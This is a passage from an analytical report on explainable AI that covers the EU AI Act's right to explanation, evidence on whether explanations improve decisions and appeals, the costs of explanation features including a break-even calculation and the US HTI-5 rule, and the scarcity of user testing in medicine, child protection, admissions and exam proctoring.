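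Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It entitles a person affected by such a decision to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers systems for school admissions, the evaluation of learning, access to public benefits and emergency triage. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the rules for medical devices in Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't apply to it. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

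It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which is outside the postponed part of the Act, and the amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so formally Article 86 already applies. But the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so an organisation could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

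Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private college that starts using admissions software in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely, while a state school would have to comply by the 2030 deadline.

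### Whether explanations lead to better appeals

The Court of Justice reasons that people can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. This is plausible, and researchers can test it, but they need to count how many appeals concern real mistakes as well as the total. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, 10% of applicants appeal, whether or not the refusal was correct, so 10 of the 100 appeals come from wrongly refused applicants. An explanation that only reassures people might halve the number of appeals to 50, with 5 from wrongly refused applicants, so the office would receive fewer complaints but also correct fewer mistakes. An explanation that helps people recognise errors might lead 40% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others to appeal. The office would then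 receive 85 appeals, still fewer than without an explanation, but 40 of them would concern real mistakes.

In Kizilcec's essay-marking experiment, an explanation that few learners could check seemed to restore trust. This gives some reason to worry that explanations may reassure people who would otherwise appeal, but the experiment did not measure appeals. A better test would plant errors in some decisions, vary the explanation, and record who appeals and whether a reviewer corrects the error. The reviewer matters as much as the explanation, because a good argument does not help an applicant if the official simply repeats the system's output.

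### Validation and the duty to explain

Some defenders of explanation consider it a duty even if it barely improves accuracy. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves within institutions that have power over them. On this view, a benefits office that refuses an application without giving reasons wrongs the applicant even if the refusal is correct, because she can't judge whether the office treated her fairly or decide what to do next.

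Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that existing methods can't reliably explain a medical AI system's individual predictions. A heat map, for example, leaves the doctor to guess what in the highlighted region influenced the prediction. They warned that requiring such explanations could create false confidence, and recommended thorough validation instead, with tests on varied groups of patients and in different hospitals. Medicine already takes this approach with drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Ghassemi and her colleagues still thought explanations could help developers examine a model's general behaviour.

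The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports them. Heat maps did not prevent the harm from a model that associated old age with pneumonia, but a validation study that reported results separately for patients over 80 would probably have kept that model out of the hospital. Durán and Jongsma make a philosophical version of the argument, holding that a record of reliable results can justify believing an opaque system. Ferrario and Loi (2022) discuss this view in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring, and they argue that explanations don't contribute to a doctor's justified trust in an AI. Explanations may, however, help patients trust the doctor and the AI together, because patients expect the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. This trust is justified only if explanations do help doctors catch mistakes, and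 the clinical experiments give little sign that they do.

Validation can also miss faults. Pneumonia patients with asthma would appear low-risk in any hospital that sends them to intensive care, so testing the model in ten such hospitals would only seem to confirm its mistaken prediction. A trial that used the model to decide whom to admit could reveal the mistake, but it would put patients at risk. Ghassemi and colleagues do not rule out developers using explanations to find such patterns first. Given the study by Adebayo and colleagues, however, a hospital should not accept normal-looking saliency maps as evidence that a model has no hidden faults.

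The case for putting validation first is strong for a diagnostic tool that a doctor uses, because the patient mainly wants the right treatment and her doctor can explain the diagnosis on medical grounds. The case is much weaker when someone is refused a benefit or school place. An applicant can't tell from a system's 95% accuracy whether her own case is among the 5% it gets wrong, and she may be the only person with both the knowledge and the motive to find out. The duty to explain also requires more than a plausible text, as the information sent to CK shows. A school or benefits office that uses a readable model can show applicants the actual rule behind the decision.

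## What explanation features cost to build and maintain

Once a school has a readable model, showing an applicant the rule takes little work, but most explanation features take more. In *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues argued that explanations are worth providing only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs. They list seven kinds of cost but don't quantify them: designing the feature and fitting it into the product, lost accuracy, keeping records of decisions, disclosing trade secrets, making the system easier to manipulate, setting precedents for later decisions, and delaying release.

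This list leaves out two large costs. People spend time reading explanations, and developers have to keep the explanations correct when the model changes.

### Design and user research

Developers can compute SHAP values with free software, so the numbers behind an explanation are usually cheap to produce. Turning them into an explanation that a nurse or pupil can use takes more effort. Beaudouin and colleagues expect design costs to be high because one explanation rarely suits every application, setting and country. A hospital that wants to give reasons to both doctors and patients has to write two versions and test each with its readers.

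Part of this work is finding out whether readers understand the model's inputs. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low, which explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what the bank means by character. They measured understanding with a questionnaire of eight or nine items per input. To limit fatigue, each participant rated only half of the inputs, but that still meant 80 to 108 answers about 10 or 12 inputs.

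The work grows with the number of inputs to the model. For the 333-input medical dataset mentioned earlier, one complete set of ratings would take at least 2,664 answers. If a hospital wanted 30 sets and each answer took ten seconds, its staff would spend 222 hours on the questionnaire. The hospital could avoid most of this work by asking only about inputs that often appear among the top reasons.

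Rossberg and colleagues used the ratings to build two simpler models, one predicting which customers would leave a phone company and the other predicting who smokes. They first selected the ten inputs that predicted best, then kept the five that people understood best. They report that the models remained accurate and that the explanations look easier to understand, but they have not yet tested the explanations on users. They accepted any adult with adequate English as a participant, and recruiting intensive care nurses instead would cost more.

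Developers can use ratings and interviews to make an explanation clearer, but they need an experiment to show whether it improves decisions. Detecting a gain as small as Haag's average takes about 1,900 people in each group, more than a hospital could recruit from its own staff. A developer who sells to many hospitals could organise a study of that size, but would have to pay for it knowing that it might show no benefit.

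### Lost accuracy

Rossberg and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether a readable model has to be less accurate. A buyer can, however, compare two models on the same past cases fairly cheaply. Even a small difference in accuracy can be expensive when there are many decisions. Suppose a service makes 20,000 decisions a year and each error costs $2,000. If a readable model makes one more error per hundred decisions than an opaque one, it would cost the service an extra $400,000 a year, probably much more than the service would spend on building explanations for the opaque model.

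Post-hoc explanations avoid this cost because they leave the model's predictions unchanged. But they may misdescribe the model, and that risk is harder to express in money.

### Records of past decisions

Someone may challenge a decision a year later, when the organisation may have replaced the model that made it. To explain the decision, the organisation has to keep the inputs, the version of the model, the output and the explanation it showed. It needs to keep the explanation because KernelSHAP and LIME give slightly different values when run again on the same inputs.

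Storing tables of numbers costs almost nothing. A record of 333 inputs takes less than three kilobytes, so 20,000 decisions fit into about 53 megabytes. Images need far more space, but a hospital has to store its X-rays anyway. Most of the expense comes from protecting the records, controlling who can read them and deciding when to delete them.

Beaudouin and colleagues point out that privacy principles generally require organisations to destroy such records as soon as possible, while explanation requires keeping them. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may be far too short for a dispute. In the Austrian credit case, more than five years passed between a first ruling in the customer's favour and the European judgment. A company that had deleted its records after six months could not have explained the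 refusal.

### Trade secrets, manipulation and privacy

Explanations can give competitors enough information to copy a model. In a risk score that adds up weighted inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose a lactate level of 4 adds 6 points to one patient's risk, and a level of 2 adds 2 points to another's. Anyone who sees both explanations can work out that each unit of lactate is worth 2 points and that the average level is 1. Neural networks are harder to copy, but many saliency maps rely on gradients, and Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an outsider can reconstruct a model from far fewer queries with gradients than with predictions alone.

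The loss depends on the model's value to its owner, who has a strong incentive to estimate it high. Secrecy can also be expensive. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a case in which Houston teachers sued their school district over performance scores from a private company's software. In 2017, a federal court let the teachers' claim go ahead because the company kept its formula secret, leaving them no way to check the scores. The district later settled and agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

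People may also use an explanation to get a result they don't deserve. There is good evidence of this from Colombia, where a poverty score decided who qualified for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that, after local officials received the formula, unusually many households scored just below the cut-off. The score did not use AI, but a risk score with a published formula and a fixed threshold would give people the same incentive to cheat.

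The risk that people will game a system once they know how it works depends on whether they can change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. A patient can't fake a lactate level, but a pupil who learns that dropout software counts replayed videos can leave them running while she does something else. The software then loses a useful signal, and the school may overlook her when she needs help. Telling her to hand in more homework is less risky, because she can hardly follow that advice without doing some work.

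Some explanations can reveal private information about people in the training data. An example-based explanation may show a real patient's record, and a rare combination of illnesses may identify her even if her name is removed. Reza Shokri and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient-based explanations can also help an attacker determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on people with HIV, that would reveal the person's diagnosis. Developers can limit these risks by restricting who sees the explanations and how many each person can request, but the restrictions take work to maintain and may inconvenience people with a legitimate complaint.

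### Precedents and delay

Beaudouin and colleagues count precedents as a cost because an explanation limits what the organisation can decide later. If a school tells a pupil that she was refused a place because of late homework, another pupil with the same record can expect the same treatment. The precedent also protects the second pupil from an arbitrary decision, so counting it only as a cost seems one-sided.

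In medicine, the greatest harm from building explanations could come from delaying the alert itself. If the San Diego sepsis alert caused the 1.9-percentage-point fall in deaths, a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year would have about 19 more deaths for each year it postponed a similar alert to finish the explanations. The hospital could avoid this delay by introducing a well-tested alert first and adding explanations on some wards later. Comparing those wards with the others would also show what the explanations contribute.

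### Repeating the work after retraining

Developers retrain models because patients, treatments and equipment change. A new version can make almost the same predictions as the old one but list different reasons for them. This happens easily when two inputs rise and fall together. Suppose two blood tests give nearly the same measure of inflammation. The old model gives 10 points to the first test and none to the second, and the new one gives 5 to each. Patients' scores hardly change, but a nurse who has learned to look for the first test in the list of reasons may now find it halfway down.

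The lung cancer comparison described earlier showed a similar pattern, with nearly identical predictions but very different LIME maps. A developer who checks only a new version's accuracy could therefore release it without noticing that its explanations have changed. Changes in how the software prepares the data can have the same effect, as Patel found when he rounded people's ages.

| What may change | What the developer or hospital has to do |
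|---|---|
| The order and size of the reasons | Run both versions on the same reference cases and compare |
| Text that mentions a factor or a cut-off | Rewrite it and have a specialist check it |
| How faithfully the method describes the model | Repeat the tests on the new version |
| What users have learned to expect | Tell them what is different and update the training material |
| Advice already given to people | Decide whether to honour it |

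The last row mainly concerns counterfactual explanations. A school may tell a pupil that ten more marks would have got her into the advanced class. If she earns them and the retrained model now requires fifteen, the explanation will have misled her about what to do, even though it was correct when she received it. The school could promise to honour such advice for a year, but it would then have to keep the old model running alongside the new one.

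A hospital that uses a commercial language model to write rationales doesn't control when the model changes. The company may replace or withdraw it, and the same instruction can then produce different text. Results from GPT-4, such as those of the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, don't show how doctors will respond to its successors, so a hospital that relied on such a test would have to repeat at least part of it when the model changes.

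Suppose, as an illustration, that each new version of the model requires 100 hours of testing and rewriting, and that 300 staff each need half an hour of training. At $120 an hour, testing and rewriting cost $12,000 and training costs $18,000. With two new versions a year, upkeep comes to $60,000. Because training is the larger expense, a developer can save a hospital money by keeping the list of reasons stable, as long as it still describes the new model faithfully.

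### What official estimates cover

Governments have estimated what transparency rules cost, but their figures are mostly for documents about an AI system as a whole. In 2021, Andrea Renda and colleagues published a study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act. They considered a system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting each of the planned requirements:

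| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. The Commission's impact assessment estimated only €6,000 to €7,000 for supplying such a system, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the user's oversight. The added cost depends largely on how much of this work developers would do without the law.

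The item closest to an explanation is the €3,627 for information, which pays for instructions on what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it may fail. A nurse needs these instructions, but they don't explain why the system flagged a particular patient.

American policy on similar information has changed direction. In January 2024, ONC, the federal office that certifies electronic health record systems, issued a rule called HTI-1. It required developers of certified systems to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied, such as a tool's purpose, its inputs, how its developers tested it and how often they update it. Again, these facts don't explain individual predictions.

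ONC expected large benefits from this requirement. According to ASTP/ONC's 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, HTI-1 could have saved up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, assuming that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate models. Less than two years after making that estimate, the office stated in the proposal that the benefits were not being realised and that the requirement should be removed.

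The main reason was that nobody seemed to be using the information. ASTP/ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local patients. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it. They also complained that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without meeting the same requirements.

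This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Certified systems had offered the information for less than a year, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened it. The complaint about clinicians came from developers, who would save money if the requirement were dropped. The information was also meant to help hospitals choose a tool, which a few people do once, so low use on the wards would not prove it worthless. But those who forecast a $3 billion saving bear the burden of proof, and their forecast depended on people reading the information. Since clinicians often skip even the explanation next to a recommendation, ONC should have tested that assumption first.

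The proposal, called HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimates that the changes to the certification programme would save developers over 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each. This total also covers other requirements, such as recording family health history, so it doesn't show how many of those hours went into source attributes.

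The proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion, which contained the source attributes, unchanged. ONC scaled back many other parts of the proposal, and the final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 28 December. Developers may still have to provide some of the information under customer contracts, medical device rules or anti-discrimination laws.

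The government expects the final rule as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). According to the same article, hospitals and clinicians object that without standard disclosures they will have to vet AI tools themselves. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will put their savings into new technology instead of lowering prices.

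The objection has some force, because a developer can document a tool once for all its customers. Suppose this takes 200 hours, and without the document each of 100 hospitals would spend 20 hours finding out the same facts, or 2,000 hours in total. If only five hospitals would read the document or, without it, investigate on their own, the requirement would save them only 100 hours, half the time the developer spent on it. It is therefore worth measuring how many hospitals use such information before a government introduces or abolishes a requirement to provide it.

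All of these official figures are forecasts, not audited records of what a developer or hospital spent. They don't include a separate cost for explaining individual decisions. A hospital that wants to know what its own feature costs will have to record the hours that developers, testers, trainers and readers spend on it.

### A costing from predictive maintenance

Engineers have come closer to including explanations in a business calculation. In predictive maintenance, a model predicts which machines will soon fail so that mechanics can repair them before they break down. *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball, 2025) examines when a readable but less accurate model is worth as much as an opaque one.

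Let $f$ be the cost of an unexpected failure and $m$ the cost of the maintenance that prevents it. Each correctly predicted failure saves $f-m$, and each false alarm wastes $m$. With $TP$ correct predictions and $FP$ false alarms, the model saves money if

$$TP\,(f-m)>FP\,m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m}{f}<\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The last fraction is the model's precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine. If 65% of alarms are genuine, maintenance has to cost less than 65% as much as a failure.

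An explanation can lower maintenance costs by showing a mechanic which part to look at. In a hypothetical example, a failure costs $10,000 and the maintenance that prevents it costs $5,000. A readable model raises 100 alarms, 65 of them genuine. Acting on all of them saves $325,000 on the genuine alarms and wastes $175,000 on the false ones, for a net saving of $150,000. An opaque model that finds the same 65 failures without any false alarms saves $325,000. If explanations cut the cost of each maintenance job by 35%, to $3,250, the readable model's net saving also reaches $325,000.

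Hughes and colleagues applied this reasoning to published results on engine faults. For one fault, a neural network had a precision of 99.86% and a readable model 64.7%. The readable model would match the network on their test if its explanations reduced maintenance costs by 35.3%. They also simulated predictions for 300 components. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations had to cut maintenance costs by 37% for the readable model to do as well as the opaque one.

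The simulation also showed a limit to what explanations could save. When maintenance cost less than 22% as much as a failure, the readable model still cost more overall, even if its explanations made maintenance free, because the failures it missed were too expensive. Much of medicine is probably below that threshold. Checking a patient for sepsis costs far less than missing a case, so if a model overlooks more cases, its explanations would have to help staff find them, not just save staff time.

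Hughes and colleagues leave out the cost of building or maintaining either model, so this is still not a full costing. They calculate how much explanations would have to save but do not measure whether mechanics save that much. They also compare two different models, while a hospital more often has to decide whether to add explanations to a model it already has.

### A break-even calculation

For that decision, the yearly value $V$ of an explanation feature is

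$$V=N\,(gL-tw-c)-M-\frac{B}{T}$$

All the values in the table are invented, and a hospital would have to replace them with its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Decisions a year | 20,000 |
| $g$ | Errors that the explanations prevent per decision, minus those they cause | Unknown |
| $L$ | Average cost of an error | $2,000 |
| $t$ | Time spent reading each explanation | 20 seconds |
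| $w$ | Cost of the reader's time | $120 an hour |
| $c$ | Computing cost of each explanation | $0.01 |
| $M$ | Upkeep per year | $60,000 |
| $B$ | Cost of building the feature | $150,000 |
| $T$ | Years of use | 3 |

Reading the explanations takes about 111 hours a year and costs $13,333. Computing costs $200, upkeep $60,000, and one year's share of the building cost is $50,000. The total is $123,533, so the feature breaks even if it prevents about 62 more errors a year than it causes, which is a gain in accuracy of 0.31 percentage points.

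Most of the cost is the same however often people use the feature, so the break-even point depends heavily on the number of decisions:

| Decisions a year | Yearly cost | Errors to prevent | Gain in accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $111,353 | 56 | 2.8 points |
| 20,000 | $123,533 | 62 | 0.31 points |
| 200,000 | $245,333 | 123 | 0.06 points |

To recover the cost of its own feature, a small hospital would need a larger gain than most experiments have found. It would be better off sharing the cost with other hospitals through a common supplier. At 200,000 decisions a year, reading the explanations becomes the largest cost, at over $133,000, so shortening them or showing them only when they are likely to matter saves the most at that volume.

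Haag's meta-analysis suggests that the average gain in accuracy could be enough to cover the feature's costs at the hospital with 20,000 decisions. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the pooled estimate corresponds to a gain of 0.9 points, which would make the feature worth about $236,000 a year after costs. The estimate from the studies at low risk of bias corresponds to 0.5 points and about $76,000. But the interval around that lower estimate runs from −0.4 to 1.4 points, or from a yearly loss of about $284,000 to a gain of about $436,000. The hospital therefore can't tell from the average whether it would gain or lose money.

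The accuracy of the AI may decide the matter. Suppose that explanations make its advice more persuasive, which raises users' accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, then

$$g=0.02\,a-0.10\,(1-a)$$

| AI accuracy | Change in users' accuracy | Net errors prevented a year | Yearly value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
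| 80% | −0.4 points | −80 | −$284,000 |
| 85% | +0.2 points | 40 | −$44,000 |
| 90% | +0.8 points | 160 | +$196,000 |
| 95% | +1.4 points | 280 | +$436,000 |

When the AI is 85% accurate, the explanations improve decisions slightly, but not enough to cover their cost. They break even at an accuracy of about 85.9%. An AI that was right 90% of the time in its developer's tests could easily fall below the break-even point with a hospital's own patients, and the explanations would then lose money.

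The $2,000 figure also averages the costs of very different errors. A hospital should use separate costs for missed disease and unnecessary treatment if it can estimate them.

The formula counts only the effect on users' decisions, so it leaves out the value of finding faults before release. If the organisation has a duty to give reasons, it can use the calculation only to choose the cheapest form of explanation that meets the duty.

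A hospital could not confirm from its own results that it had reached the break-even point. If users were right 85% of the time, it would need about 200,000 decisions with explanations and another 200,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.31 percentage points. At 20,000 decisions a year, that would take about two decades. But it could measure reading time and upkeep within months, and use past cases with known outcomes to test whether its staff reject more of the AI's wrong advice when they see explanations.

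## How little has been tested in ethically sensitive settings

Most research on explanation methods doesn't test them on people, though a hospital could test its own explanations on past cases within months. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Of these, 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested a human evaluation, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some kind of study with people.

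### Checking the 0.7% figure

The true share must be higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", or a test with 30 radiologists. Suh and colleagues also left out workshop papers, but their total includes some papers in which scientists use explanations to make discoveries, and these hardly need a user study. They calculate that even if there were really ten times as many human studies, the share would be only 7%.

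Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share with user studies would be 3.3%, although the two teams may not have searched the same literature. Reviews of narrower sets of papers report higher shares. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, cite one review in which a fifth of the papers included a user evaluation and another, of 62 studies, in which 59% did. The share depends heavily on which papers a review includes, but it is small across the whole field.

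Many of the existing studies are poor. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants considered the method explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they examined did not compare explanations with a baseline or placebo, and used participants and conditions that did not closely resemble real ones.

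The lack of placebos matters most when a study measures satisfaction. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than no explanation, so a no-explanation baseline is too easy to beat. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a stricter design that compares no explanation, a placebo and an explanation people can act on. It measures people's performance as well as their satisfaction.

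The shortage of testing may persist because researchers get more credit for inventing methods than for evaluating them. Srinivas's *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* describes a survey of explainability papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. Most accepted papers proposed new methods, and very few dealt with applications or evaluation.

### Medicine

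Medicine has more user studies than most fields, but many papers that seem to contain one are unusable. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 healthcare papers in detail and kept 82.

| Reason for exclusion | Papers |
|---|---|
| No user study | 84 |
| Did not evaluate the explanation | 39 |
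| A person played the part of the AI | 19 |
| Missing details of the study | 19 |
| Participants had no relevant knowledge | 18 |
| No AI component | 12 |
| Not peer-reviewed | 1 |

The 274 papers don't represent all healthcare papers on explainable AI, because the researchers had already screened titles and abstracts for user studies and kept the doubtful cases. We therefore can't conclude that 31% of papers in the field have no user study. Some of the excluded papers may also be informative. The review would have excluded two of the X-ray experiments described earlier because radiologists prepared the advice that doctors believed came from an AI, but both experiments measured how doctors respond to advice. There is a stronger case for excluding the 18 papers with unsuitable participants. If people with no medical training judge explanations of breast cancer predictions, we learn little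 about what an oncologist would do.

In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues examined 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical practitioners evaluated explanations. Most had ten or fewer participants. In 24 studies, the practitioners gave opinions on the explanations without making any decision about a patient. Researchers did not test for statistical significance in 29 studies and registered none of the 42 in advance, so they could choose afterwards which results to emphasise. Rosenbacke similarly found that all ten studies of clinicians' trust had at least a moderate risk of bias.

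Half of the 42 studies reported a positive effect, and 14 reported a mixed one. Only one reported a result that was not positive, and that concerned how compact a display was. But in the survey's breakdown of reported effects, only two studies compared an AI with explanations to one without them, and many of the others had no comparison.

### Child protection

Ethically sensitive settings are those where decisions affect liberty, family, death, mental health or life chances, and the people affected can hardly refuse or undo them. In US child protection, for example, screeners at local agencies decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. In 2018, agencies received 4.3 million reports, investigated 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated. If screeners miss a case, a child can die. A needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress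 and damage a parent's job prospects.

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct work on explanations in this setting. The researchers worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. The model uses 461 inputs, such as the parents' ages and earlier reports, to estimate how likely an agency is to remove a child from home within two years, and gives the result as a score from 1 to 20.

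The researchers first watched the screeners work without the score. A team usually spent five to ten minutes on a report, and much of that time went to listing and weighing the factors that raised or lowered the risk to the child. Three teams then decided real past referrals using the score. Zytek and colleagues built five displays to go with the score and concluded that the most useful was a feature attribution, which resembles the weighing that screeners already do.

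That resemblance could mislead screeners. The model predicts whether an agency will remove a child from home, not whether the child is being abused. If earlier court cases make removal more likely, they will raise the score, but a screener could read them as evidence that the child is in danger now.

Zytek and colleagues formally tested their displays with 13 screeners and 12 people without screening expertise. They collected useful feedback on the design but left the effect on screening decisions to later work. They designed the displays for agency staff, so the study also can't show whether a parent could understand or dispute a score.

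The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used since 2016, has received much more scrutiny. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), two researchers analysed its ethics before launch and an independent team evaluated its impact afterwards. But this scrutiny has mostly concerned the tool's score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the score condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a single number for the worker who takes the call.

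The same paper also examined cases in which a technical fault had caused the tool to display incorrect scores. Workers followed its recommendation less often in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice that a score seemed wrong without seeing the reasons for it. Reasons might have helped them catch more errors, or persuaded them to accept some of the incorrect scores they rejected.

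*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that workers reduced racial bias by overriding the Allegheny tool. The shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation would have differed by 20% if workers had always followed the tool, but differed by 9% with the workers' own decisions. The smaller difference gives some reason to keep workers' judgement in the process, though it doesn't prove that they picked the right children. It also doesn't show whether explanations would strengthen that judgement.

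*Better Together?* (2025) tested a similar tool in a field experiment with real referrals. After a team had heard the full account of the allegation, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up each child's score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a response. The workers knew what information went into the score but received no explicit explanation of why it was high or low, so this was equivalent to the AI-only condition in the laboratory studies. A similar experiment could also give some teams the reasons for the score.

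Researchers have asked affected families for their views on AI tools in child welfare, but mainly about the use of these tools in general. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions* cites work in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefits in some proposed uses but worried about bias and wanted a person to stay involved. These interviews did not test whether an explanation would help a parent correct a false record.

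### Predictions of death, suicide risk and organ transplants

Hospitals have studied explanations of mortality predictions mostly while designing the software. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues) reviewed 11 tools in development. One predicted which patients in a children's intensive care unit would die. Its developers showed five displays to 21 physicians and nurses, who wanted, among other things, to see the risk as a percentage. Their comments can improve a display, but they don't show whether it would change what doctors tell parents or when they suggest stopping treatment.

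In a trial that Christopher Manz and colleagues published in 2020, a model identified cancer patients at high risk of dying within six months, and messages prompted 78 clinicians to talk with these patients about their wishes. Among high-risk patients, such conversations took place at 15.2% of visits with the prompts, compared with 3.6% before. The trial included over 14,000 patients but did not compare prompts with and without reasons for the prediction. Reasons might matter a great deal here, because a doctor who sees that weight loss drove the prediction could start the conversation with something the patient has already noticed.

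Suicide prevention has a similar gap. Colin Walsh and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 2025 in which a model flagged patients at three neurology clinics for a suicide risk assessment. Doctors carried out the assessment after 42% of alerts that interrupted their work but only 4% of alerts that appeared quietly in the patient's chart. The trial did not test whether giving reasons for an alert helped. Adding reasons to an alert that doctors rarely act on would probably achieve little.

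The closest test of explanations in mental health is a 2021 study in which Maia Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described to them, some with an AI's recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, as judged against those of an expert panel. The clinicians chose worse than they did alone when a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation. These results resemble those for chest X-rays, but a wrong antidepressant is harder to recognise because weeks may pass before it is clear that a drug isn't working. The patients were fictional, so none could take part in choosing the treatment.

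Van Dort and colleagues include interviews with 14 physicians about a tool that predicts infection and organ loss within 90 days of a kidney transplant. Such a tool helps doctors care for someone who has already received a kidney. Allocation is a different decision because giving the organ to one patient means refusing it to another. A useful test would have to measure whether both patients could understand the ranking and whether the refused patient could spot a mistake in her data, which can't be learned from physicians' opinions.

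### Admissions and exam proctoring

Reviews of explainable AI in education cover methods far more than effects, but there is one useful experiment on university admissions. In 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm made admissions decisions. Some could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, and some saw the algorithm's inner workings. Both features improved their understanding, and changing the details helped more but took longer. Neither the kind of explanation nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions.

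Participants learned how the algorithm worked without automatically approving of it, which could give a university some reassurance. But none of them had a personal stake in the decision. A rejected applicant has more reason to study an explanation and to doubt it. The experiment also measured understanding, and someone may understand a rule perfectly without noticing that the university applied it to the wrong exam results.

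Proctoring software watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags behaviour that might be cheating. In 2021, Laura Bergmans and colleagues tested one such product, Proctorio, on 30 computer science students. They asked six to cheat and five others to act nervously but work honestly. The software flagged none of the cheats, and a human reviewer caught one. The study tested the flags but not the reasons for them. Unlike most studies in sensitive settings, however, it drew its participants from the group that such software monitors, and the researchers knew who had cheated.

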